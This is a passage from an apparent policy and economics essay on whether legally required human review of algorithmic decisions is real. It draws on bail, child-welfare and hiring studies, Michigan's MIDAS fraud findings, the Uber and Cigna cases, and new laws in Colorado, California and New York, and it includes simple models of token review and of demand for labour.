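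Officers in American immigration detention showed much less independence. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that after their tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often, although it now made many more of them. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone, which counteracted that small increase. The officers may have seen the change as their employer's policy, whereas the Allegheny fault was an accident that nobody had an interest in defending.

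*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. For a random set of households, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. They did not have to use the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of cases.

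Hospitals keep records whether or not anyone investigates a family, so the researchers could measure harm to children the teams had decided not to visit. Access to the score reduced injury-related hospital admissions by 21%. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

Teams with access to the score chose better among the reports, without carrying out more investigations or simply picking the children with the highest scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. The model used the family's history but not the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led staff to talk more about what had changed in a family. The benefits came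 almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss.

The algorithm could not decide alone in the trial, partly because state law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated how it would have performed, using assumptions that favoured it. Teams with access to the score still appeared to do slightly better than the algorithm would have, although the difference was not statistically significant. Relying on the algorithm alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign that this would have prevented more harm.

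They also considered a rule that would require staff to investigate every child with a very high score. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff could not see the score, and only 0.1 above when they could. The rule would have added little once staff could see the score.

A newer trial also found benefits, but staff there responded differently. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care or received services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The supervisors seem to have helped children by acting on the score, so this trial supports human judgement less than the Colorado result does.

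### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MIDAS, allows a rare comparison of error rates with and without human involvement. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MIDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state first re-examined cases MIDAS had decided alone, then about 28,000 that it had identified but staff had also handled to some extent. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts for the first group, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the counts for the second.

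| | Software alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings overturned | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share overturned | 93.5% | 47.5% |

The figures in the second column date from May 2017, when the agency was about halfway through that group. Crootof and colleagues give a slightly lower figure, 44%, for cases with human review. The agency had completed its review by August, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

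The gap between the two groups is too large for staff to have caused all of it. In the first group, the software made about 14 false accusations for every true one, while the second group had about 0.9. If both groups had started with the same mix, staff would have had to dismiss about 94% of the false accusations without losing any true ones, which is far better than the reviewers in the experiments did. Staff would also have had to dismiss nearly 200,000 accusations to leave 28,000, which is hard to believe because the system flagged only 53,633 cases in all.

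The cases that the MIDAS software decided alone probably differed from the start from those that staff helped decide. Many of the people charged by the software for not answering its questionnaire may never have seen it. Government Technology reports that MIDAS also processed cases going back to 2007, and that the agency's older cases were more complicated, partly because they relied on converted data. If the software decided more of these alone, its error rate would have been higher for that reason too.

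Nearly half of the findings were still wrong when staff were involved. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wage information. Averaging can make a woman who worked in January and claimed benefits in March look as if she earned wages while claiming. An official who checks only the averaged figures will miss the error. To catch it, the official has to find out which weeks the claimant worked.

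Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a legal settlement later made the change binding, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan therefore required human review, but the agency's published error rates cover only earlier findings. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer said he still got calls every day about similar problems. These calls can't establish an error rate, but they suggest that review did not fix every problem.

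### When overriding a model helps

People seem to improve on a model most when they have relevant information that the model lacks. In the bail study, the best and worst judges used the information in the algorithm in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026) calls this evidence suggestive because the sample of judges is small.

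Extra information also misled many judges. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. A law that gives reviewers the whole file may therefore make some of them less accurate, unless they also learn which facts predict the outcome.

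Feedback could teach officials and managers, but much of the feedback at work is missing or one-sided. A judge may hear that a defendant she released committed a violent crime, but she can't find out whether someone she detained would have been harmless. The managers in the hiring study mostly recruited workers without supervising them, so they may not have noticed how soon the people they hired as exceptions quit. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more feedback about the quality of their hires, which sounds sensible, though none of these studies tested it.

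Public pressure does not seem to improve judges' decisions much. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed.

How well people choose which outputs to change matters more than how often they change them, as the error formula for the experiments implies. In the hiring study, managers who made fewer exceptions hired workers who stayed longer, which suggests that people should rarely override a model. But the better and worse bail judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and the immigration officers might have done better to override their tool more. A cap on overrides would prevent many bad ones in the mid-Atlantic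 city but would also restrict the few judges whose overrides reduced misconduct.

A recommendation can also influence people by changing what they risk when they disagree with it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases a defendant on the tool's advice can point to that advice if he offends, but a judge who overrides advice to detain him has to defend the release herself.

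## Whether a legal duty produces real review

The judges, managers and social workers in the field studies were already making the decisions before they were given a model to advise them. A legal duty of review often applies where an organisation has already automated a decision to save staff time and now has to put a person back. Many rules apply only when no human is involved, so the organisation's cheapest response is to add a human who does almost nothing.

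Suppose a company's software rejects 1,000 job applicants a month. A recruiter who spends six minutes reviewing each application needs 100 hours. A clerk who approves each rejection in five seconds needs less than an hour and a half. If the regulator counts the clerk's approval as human involvement, the company avoids rules on purely automated decisions while barely changing how it hires. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) traces the name for this practice, "quasi-automation", to a 2019 article by the researcher Ben Wagner, who warned that such rules would not cover decisions that a person rubber-stamps.

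Let r be the cost of really reviewing a case, t the cost of a token review, F the penalty for a token review and p the chance that an authority detects and penalises it. Real review is the cheaper choice only if

p > (r − t) / F

If real review costs $102 and a token review costs $2, a penalty of $500 makes real review worthwhile only if the authority penalises more than one token review in five. With a penalty of $20,000, the threshold falls to one in 200. These amounts are the maximum penalties per violation under new laws in California and Colorado, respectively. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and managers who want good decisions, all of which favour real review.

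### European courts look behind the signature

The EU's data protection authorities warned in their 2017 guidelines on Article 22 that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. They gave the example of an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result.

In the SCHUFA case, the human decision-maker worked for a bank and the model belonged to a credit bureau. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would have no way to get an explanation of the score, because the bank would not know how the bureau had calculated it and the bureau would not owe them an explanation.

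The court therefore considered how lenders use a score in practice as well as how they are free to use it. It did not say how often a bank must depart from scores before it stops "drawing strongly" on them. SCHUFA said afterwards that most of its customers found the score important but rarely decisive on its own. A regulator could test this claim only by checking each lender's records.

Token reviewers can also be a company's own staff. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber replied that a specialist risk team had examined the cases, and in 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic, because the company had not explained the staff's qualifications or knowledge and nobody had heard the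 drivers in person. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used in automated decisions about drivers.

The appeal court put the burden of proof on Uber. Drivers can't see what happens inside a risk team, so a rule that made them prove the review was fake would rarely help them. In October 2023, the District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the appeal ruling.

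### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud or when customers' ratings of the drivers were too low. If the low ratings persisted, it deactivated the accounts permanently. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

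The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The Board says the conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022, but *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives the dates as 2020 to 2022.

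Gore-Langton calls Uber's fine the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The law caps such fines at 4% of worldwide turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that Uber's fine is about 46% of the maximum. The authority has not published how many drivers the software locked out, or how the fine is divided between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers. Other companies therefore can't work out what it would cost them to leave a decision unreviewed.

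Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. No court has yet given a final ruling. The company told reporters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. The last assurance covers only permanent deactivation, but according to the Board's summary, Uber has stopped the violations.

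The fine shows that ignoring Article 22 can be very expensive. It is much weaker evidence about token review, because the authority found that no human was involved in the decisions. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said they "should have been looked at first by a human being". A company could respond by paying someone to look at each decision for five seconds. The Amsterdam appeal ruling is the better warning against such token review, although it cost Uber far less.

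The fine also came four years after the conduct ended. Even if Uber loses its appeal, the money goes to the Dutch state, and drivers who want compensation will have to claim it separately.

### Employers who thought they had a human

Some organisations may sincerely believe that their human review is real. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, asked employers how they used automated recruitment tools. Most described the tools as decision support, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who advanced to the next stage. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

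In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she reads the green candidates' answers, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although she clicked the button herself. One vacancy can therefore produce both solely automated decisions and decisions with real human review, and the red candidates, who need that review most, are unlikely to get it.

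The ICO also rejects the argument that people were involved because they designed the scoring model. Designers do their work before anyone applies, so they can't change the result for a particular candidate. Some employers don't involve people in rejections at all. The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

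The ICO says employers can either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. This is an underrated advantage of Britain's new law. Employers can now usually admit that rejections are solely automated without having to fit one of the old exceptions, so they have less reason to use a token reviewer. They still have some reason to do so, because an employer who claims real involvement avoids having to offer the safeguards.

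Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is less satisfied with the law. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections, along with a lack of transparency and of effective remedies. The committee heard about AI systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It thinks technology companies are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, although these organisations are often in a worse position to identify risks.

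The committee wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, and it wants whoever is best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it. This would address a weakness that the ICO's choice leaves in place. Under that choice, a hiring manager can carefully read the answers of every candidate the tool rates red and still not know why it marks down people with career breaks.

### Doctors who sign insurance denials

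The American health insurer Cigna is a stark example of token review. In many states, the law required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer could refuse it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's software compared each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged any that did not match its list. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

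That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes per claim, the doctors would have needed 25,000 hours. Cigna replied that the process covered common, fairly inexpensive tests and helped it to pay doctors faster. It also said that the process did not prevent anyone from getting care, since it took place after treatment. But patients could still have to pay the bill themselves.

In 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action by policyholders against Cigna to proceed. A federal judge in Minnesota did the same in a case against UnitedHealth over software that predicted how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. Neither judge determined what the insurers' reviewers had actually done. Both cases are partly contract disputes, because the insurers' plan documents indicated that medical staff would make coverage decisions. A patient may therefore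 be able to enforce a promise of human review even where a statute gives her no right to sue.

State legislatures responded with more detailed duties. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves decisions about medical necessity for a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, who must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

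These laws improve on only requiring a doctor's signature, since a doctor who never opens the file plainly breaks them. But neither law sets a minimum review time or requires the doctor to record her findings. An inspector who wants to know whether she considered the patient's history would need the insurer's computer logs. The reporters arrived at the 1.2-second figure in roughly this way.

### New York's hiring law

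Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an annual bias audit, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The law does not require human review, but whether it applies depends on the human's role. The city's rules apply it only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached on other grounds. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions.

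The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer without an audit might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have concluded that its recruiters keep enough discretion that the law doesn't cover the tool. An outsider can't tell which is true, so the researchers call this "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

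The city did little to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. In the formula, p was close to zero, and no realistic fine could have made up for that.

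### California requires corroboration

Governor Newsom signed SB 947, one of the Californian bills in Khan's survey, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel records, work samples, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

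If a reviewer does nothing, the machine's output stands under an override right but not under SB 947, which requires someone to support it.

SmarterArticles doubts that this is enough, because the reviewer may be checking the system's output against the system's own data. Suppose a warehouse system flags a packer for working too slowly. Her supervisor also rated her as slow in her last evaluation, but based that rating on the same system's weekly report. The evaluation seems to corroborate the flag, but neither records that the packer's scanner was faulty. The law would work better if the supporting information had to come from a source other than the system or its data.

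Employers may also argue that they did not "primarily" rely on the system. Enforcement also looks weak, because the penalty is at most $500 per violation, workers cannot sue under the law, and they learn about the system's role only after the employer has acted. An earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used.

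### Colorado presumes that a score mattered

Colorado has made the most direct attempt to address human review that exists in name only. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, replaces the state's 2024 AI law. It covers employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. The law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Someone who receives an adverse decision can then ask for an explanation and meaningful human review.

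California's privacy rules don't apply to a business that uses a qualified reviewer, but IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that in Colorado a system can still be covered even if it only assists a human.

An employer could still claim that its manager saw the score and ignored it. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November to deal with this. If a system ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person, and someone at the company reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, including that he:

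- independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and the subject expertise to conduct his own review.

Evidence that the company made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because he saw the scores, but he can probably rebut it with evidence of his review. He can't rebut it if he simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

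If the employer succeeds, the law doesn't cover the tool, and a rejected candidate loses the statutory right to a second review. That seems acceptable if the first review was real. If the employer fails, the candidate can request a review, which the employer must confirm within 10 days and finish within 45. The statute requires the reviewer to have authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, have training, understand the main factors behind the output and "not default to the system output". The rules also prohibit the reviewer from using AI assistance.

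The ban on AI assistance bars reviewers from evading the duty by having a second model write the review, but it may also deprive them of real help. In one of the trials with physicians, doctors scored higher when ratings from other models indicated which recommendations to doubt. Colorado's reviewers could not use such ratings.

Business groups objected to the law's reach. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked for the opposite presumption, that a general-purpose AI tool falls outside the law if a human keeps full authority to decide. That would restore most of the incentive to add a human reviewer in name only, since an employer can grant authority in a job description without giving anyone time to use it. The US Chamber of Commerce also wanted a narrower presumption. On its behalf, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making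 Technology Act* that the state never estimated the cost of compliance. The criticism is fair, because the rules depend on how much time a reviewer spends.

The law also has a large gap, because it requires companies to provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules spell out when companies can decline a request. But companies could easily make cost their usual excuse for refusing review of high-volume decisions, where they are also most tempted to offer only token review.

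Enforcement is also uncertain. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law and that the maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation. Companies get 60 days to correct a violation, so they may pay nothing for the first token reviews the state discovers. The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. According to Staney, a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that xAI brought the case in April against the earlier law.

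### How an inspector could recognise real review

The laws and cases rely on four main signs that a review was real, and organisations can game all of them.

| Sign of real review | Where it appears | Cheapest way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reports on Cigna; Colorado's rules | Leave files open on the screen |
| Override rate | SCHUFA judgment; Colorado's rules | Override a quota of cases that hardly matter |
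| Authority | EU guidelines; California's privacy rules; Colorado's statute | Write it into the job description |
| Independent evidence | SB 947; Colorado's rules | Attach records that repeat the system's own data |

Review times are most useful for identifying the worst cases. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who keeps the file open for five minutes may be doing something else. Averages can also hide quick refusals. A hiring manager who spends two hours in total on 20 green candidates and one second on each of 180 red ones averages 37 seconds per candidate. An inspector should therefore measure the time spent on refusals separately.

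The override rate is hard to interpret, though it is easy to calculate. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 housing claims wrong, and two officials each override it 35 times, a rate of 3.5%. The first corrects 30 errors and spoils 5 right decisions, which leaves 25 errors. The second picks 35 claims at random, so she corrects about 2 errors and spoils about 33 right decisions, which leaves about 81 errors. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is suspicious unless the model is nearly perfect, but a regulator that set a minimum rate would encourage officials to override decisions at random.

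Formal authority to override a system is, by itself, weak evidence that anyone reviews its decisions. In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its warehouse system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity without input from supervisors. About 300 full-time workers at the Baltimore warehouse in question had lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. Amazon answered criticism by saying that supervisors could override the system, but that does not show how often they did.

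A more useful question is what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) provided that senior managers must not steer the reviewer and that the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the appraisals and workloads of reviewers who often override the AI with those of reviewers who never do.

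Independent evidence is probably the best of the four, because it leaves a record and takes work to fake. A clerk can click in five seconds, but he needs several minutes to find two documents and explain how they bear on the case, even if he has already decided to agree with the machine. In the formula, this raises t, the effort a token review takes, and so reduces the effort saved by faking. The same Colorado draft would have let the person affected say what she contests and supply further evidence. This makes faking harder still, because an inspector can check whether the reviewer dealt with what she sent, and it gives the reviewer information the model lacked.

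A regulator could directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by adding deliberately wrong outputs to their queues, counting how many they correct, and withdrawing the rest before they affect anyone. An agency could still game the test by warning its staff or planting only obvious mistakes, so someone outside the agency would have to design the cases. The regulator would also have to count how often reviewers override correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything.

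### Compliance and better decisions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether a person really took part in decisions, and it does not establish that human involvement improves them. Uber now has human review, but nobody has published how many drivers it wrongly locks out compared with 2022. The ICO found that managers neglected candidates rated red, but it did not test whether those candidates were any good. Even if every employer in New York had posted its audit, that alone would not have made hiring fairer. Compliance can also reduce accuracy if a company replaces a token reviewer who changes nothing with a diligent one who introduces more errors than she corrects.

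The physician-review laws may offer the best chance to measure outcomes, because they took effect in different states at different times. Researchers could compare how often patients in California and Arizona win appeals against denials before and after each law, using states that did not change their rules as a control. Most patients never appeal, so independent doctors would also need to re-examine a random sample of all denials.

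They would also have to count how many claims insurers refuse. If a doctor's time costs $180 an hour, five minutes of review costs $15, and an insurer may decide to pay a doubtful $12 claim instead of reviewing it. Fewer patients would then face wrongful refusals even though no doctor had caught a mistake, but the insurer would also pay some claims it was entitled to refuse.

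## How a required reviewer changes the demand for labour

Suppose an accountant takes an hour to prepare a simple tax return and charges $60. Then an AI system becomes able to prepare such returns, and the law requires an accountant to review each return before the client files it. Whether accountants end up with more work or less depends on how long the review takes and how many more people want the service once it is cheaper.

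Let r be the review share, c the machine's cost as a fraction of the old cost of a return, and ε (the elasticity of demand) the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If accountants compete on price, the new price is r + c times the old one. With a constant ε, clients order (r + c)^(−ε) times as many returns, each of which takes r hours instead of one. Human hours, relative to before, are therefore

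r(r + c)^(−ε)

Suppose the review takes six minutes (r = 0.1) and the machine costs nothing (c = 0), so the price falls to $6. If ε is 0.5, clients order about three times as many returns, and accountants' hours fall to 32% of their old level. If ε is 1, clients order ten times as many and hours stay the same. If ε is 1.5, they order about 32 times as many and hours rise to 316% of their old level. If the work were fully automated and no review were required, accountants' hours would fall to zero whatever the value of ε.

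In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In the formula, total hours stay the same if ε is 1 and the machine is free. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in this position might have less legal work, and that the outcome depends partly on whether cheaper and better service attracts enough new clients. The economist James Bessen made the same point about automation in general, according to *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025).

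Demand for many of the decisions that review laws cover hardly responds to price. A benefits agency gets about the same number of housing claims however cheaply it decides them, so the price elasticity of demand, ε, is close to zero. If a six-minute review replaces an hour of work, about a tenth of the old hours remain. Demand for tax returns is also limited, since most people need only one a year. Legal advice may be different, because many people who can't afford a lawyer now would use one at a tenth of the price.

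### Competition over review time

The rule caps output at 1/r cases per hour of review, or ten returns an hour in the example. Firms can raise this cap only by speeding up review, not by using a faster machine, so competition gives them a strong reason to shorten reviews.

Suppose the machine costs 1% of the old price, or $0.60 per return. A firm that spends six minutes on each review has to charge $6.60. A rival whose accountant approves each return in five seconds can charge $0.68. Unless clients or inspectors can tell the two kinds of review apart, the careful firm will lose most of its business. The table shows total hours if the whole industry moves to five-second reviews.

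| Review time per return | Hours if ε = 0.5 | Hours if ε = 1 | Hours if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 70% | 98% | 137% |
| 6 minutes | 30% | 91% | 274% |
| 72 seconds | 12% | 67% | 385% |
| 5 seconds | 1% | 12% | 114% |
| 1.2 seconds | 0.3% | 3% | 32% |

As review time per return (r) shrinks, total hours eventually fall towards zero at every elasticity as long as the machine costs something, because the price can't fall below the machine's cost. But if ε is above 1, hours first rise, peaking at r = c/(ε − 1), which is 72 seconds in the last column. Until review time falls to that point, accountants would get more total hours by reviewing each return less carefully, so a union that cared only about hours might not object to a speed-up that should worry clients.

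Firms can also shorten reviews honestly, for example with software that shows the accountant the payslip behind each figure. In the formula, this has the same effect as rubber-stamping. Only the law's definition of review, and its enforcement, can separate the two. For instance, a duty to gather independent evidence sets a minimum for r.

The review share should also include all the work that automation creates. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, counts the hours that people spend on exceptions, verification, correction and maintenance, and shows that automating most cases can still increase the total. Suppose a machine handles 900 of 1,000 one-hour cases. If each of the 100 exceptions takes four hours, checking each of the other 900 cases takes half an hour, and corrections and maintenance take 200 hours, people work 1,050 hours instead of 1,000. The review share r is then above 1,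 and a firm that had counted all these hours would not have bought the machine.

### Review as a tax on each automated case

For the client, the review requirement works like a $6 tax on every automated return. As the machine gets cheaper, this charge grows relative to the machine's cost. Review doubles the price when the machine costs $6 and multiplies it by eleven when the machine costs $0.60. A very demanding rule works as a ban, since nobody will use the machine if r + c is above 1.

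A tax gives the $6 to the government and leaves the accountant free to do something else for those six minutes, whereas the review requirement gives her the $6 but uses up her time. Clients get something for their money if her review catches errors. Otherwise, the rule has all the costs of the tax and also wastes her work.

A review requirement acts as a tax only where firms would otherwise have automated a task fully, and often they would not have. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that the cost of making an AI system more accurate rises steeply as it approaches perfection, so the cheapest choice is often to automate part of a task and pay people to do the rest. They studied 420 tasks that computer vision could help with, using a survey of 3,778 experts to find out how accurate each task had to be. For a single firm, automation was worthwhile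 for only about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of that saving came from partial automation.

A rule that requires six minutes of review adds no demand for labour if the firm would have paid for ten anyway. But Li and colleagues find that when many firms share one AI service, they spread its fixed cost, and the systems they adopt typically leave people only a small share of the work. Language models are usually shared in this way. As such services spread, review rules may therefore more often require more review than firms would otherwise pay for.

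The cost of a rule also depends on how many checks it requires. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a series of steps. A firm can have AI do several steps in a row, which they call a chain, and have a person verify only the last output. If the check fails, the AI starts the chain again. The expected human time is

time for one check / probability that every step in the chain succeeds

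In one of their examples, three steps would take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. AI succeeds at them with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9, and checking the last step takes a person 4 units. If AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, the job takes an average of 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. If the law required a person to check every AI step separately, the firm would do best to use AI only for the last step, and the job would take 35.4 units, only slightly less than the 39 it takes without AI. Requiring review of only the final decision therefore preserves much less human work than requiring review of every step.

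The model assumes that a look at the last output reveals any earlier failure. Michigan's averaged wage figures are a reason to doubt this.

### AI that may only advise

The formula treats all accountants as alike. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) model which workers gain and which lose when AI can act alone and when it cannot. Each person in the model has a knowledge level z between 0 and 1, the share of problems she can solve by herself, and each solved problem produces one unit of output.

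Some people become workers, who try problems first, and others become solvers, who help when a worker gets stuck. Each request for help takes up a fraction h of the solver's time. Workers with knowledge z get stuck on a share 1 − z of their problems, so one solver can support

n(z) = 1/[h(1 − z)]

of them. If h is 0.5 and the workers' knowledge is 0.6, a solver can support five. With a solver whose knowledge is 0.9, the team solves 90% of its five problems and produces 4.5 units on average, whereas the same six people working separately would produce 3.9. More knowledgeable workers need less help, so a solver can support more of them, and the best solvers end up with the best workers.

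In the model, AI consists of many identical agents, each using one unit of computing power. Autonomous agents can do whatever a person with the same knowledge could, including working alone, working under a human solver or advising human workers. Non-autonomous agents can only advise.

Ide and Talamàs assume that there is more computing power than people can work with. Spare autonomous agents therefore work alone, and the price of renting one equals what it produces by itself. Spare non-autonomous agents sit idle, so the price of renting one falls to zero. Output is lower when AI cannot act alone because these idle agents produce nothing. If they could solve 85% of problems, the economy would lose 85 units of output for every 100 agents left idle.

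The table gives wages calculated from their equations for one of their examples, in which people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, h is 0.5 and the AI's knowledge is 0.85.

| Person's knowledge | No AI | Autonomous AI | Non-autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 (same as the AI) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 1 (highest) | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

The least knowledgeable people do best with AI that only advises. They can solve 85% of their problems with its help, and because the advice is free, they keep everything they produce. When AI is autonomous, their employer has to pay for an adviser that could earn money working alone, and that payment takes half of what they produce.

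The most knowledgeable people prefer autonomous AI because each of them can supervise about 13 agents that do the routine work. With non-autonomous AI, they have no agents to supervise, and human workers can turn to the free AI instead of to them. In this example, the most knowledgeable people then earn less than they did before AI. People who know as much as the AI lose in both cases, but they lose more when it can replace them completely.

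Weaker autonomous AI is worse for the least knowledgeable workers because it takes over routine work and draws the best problem solvers away to supervise it, leaving human workers with help from less knowledgeable people. Below a certain level of AI knowledge, only people near the top of the knowledge range gain. Total labour income still rises, and the owners of computing power earn income they would not get from AI that can only advise.

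Nobody loses a job in the main model, because Ide and Talamàs assume that there are always more problems worth attempting than people and AI agents to attempt them. In an extension where there is more computing power than there are problems to use it on, everyone less knowledgeable than the autonomous AI becomes unemployed. A benefits office with a fixed number of claims is more like the extension than the main model.

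### How closely this matches a review rule

Ide and Talamàs write that AI may lack autonomy "for technical or regulatory reasons", and present their results as a trade-off regulators face between output and equality. Their model does not establish that human review requirements help the least skilled.

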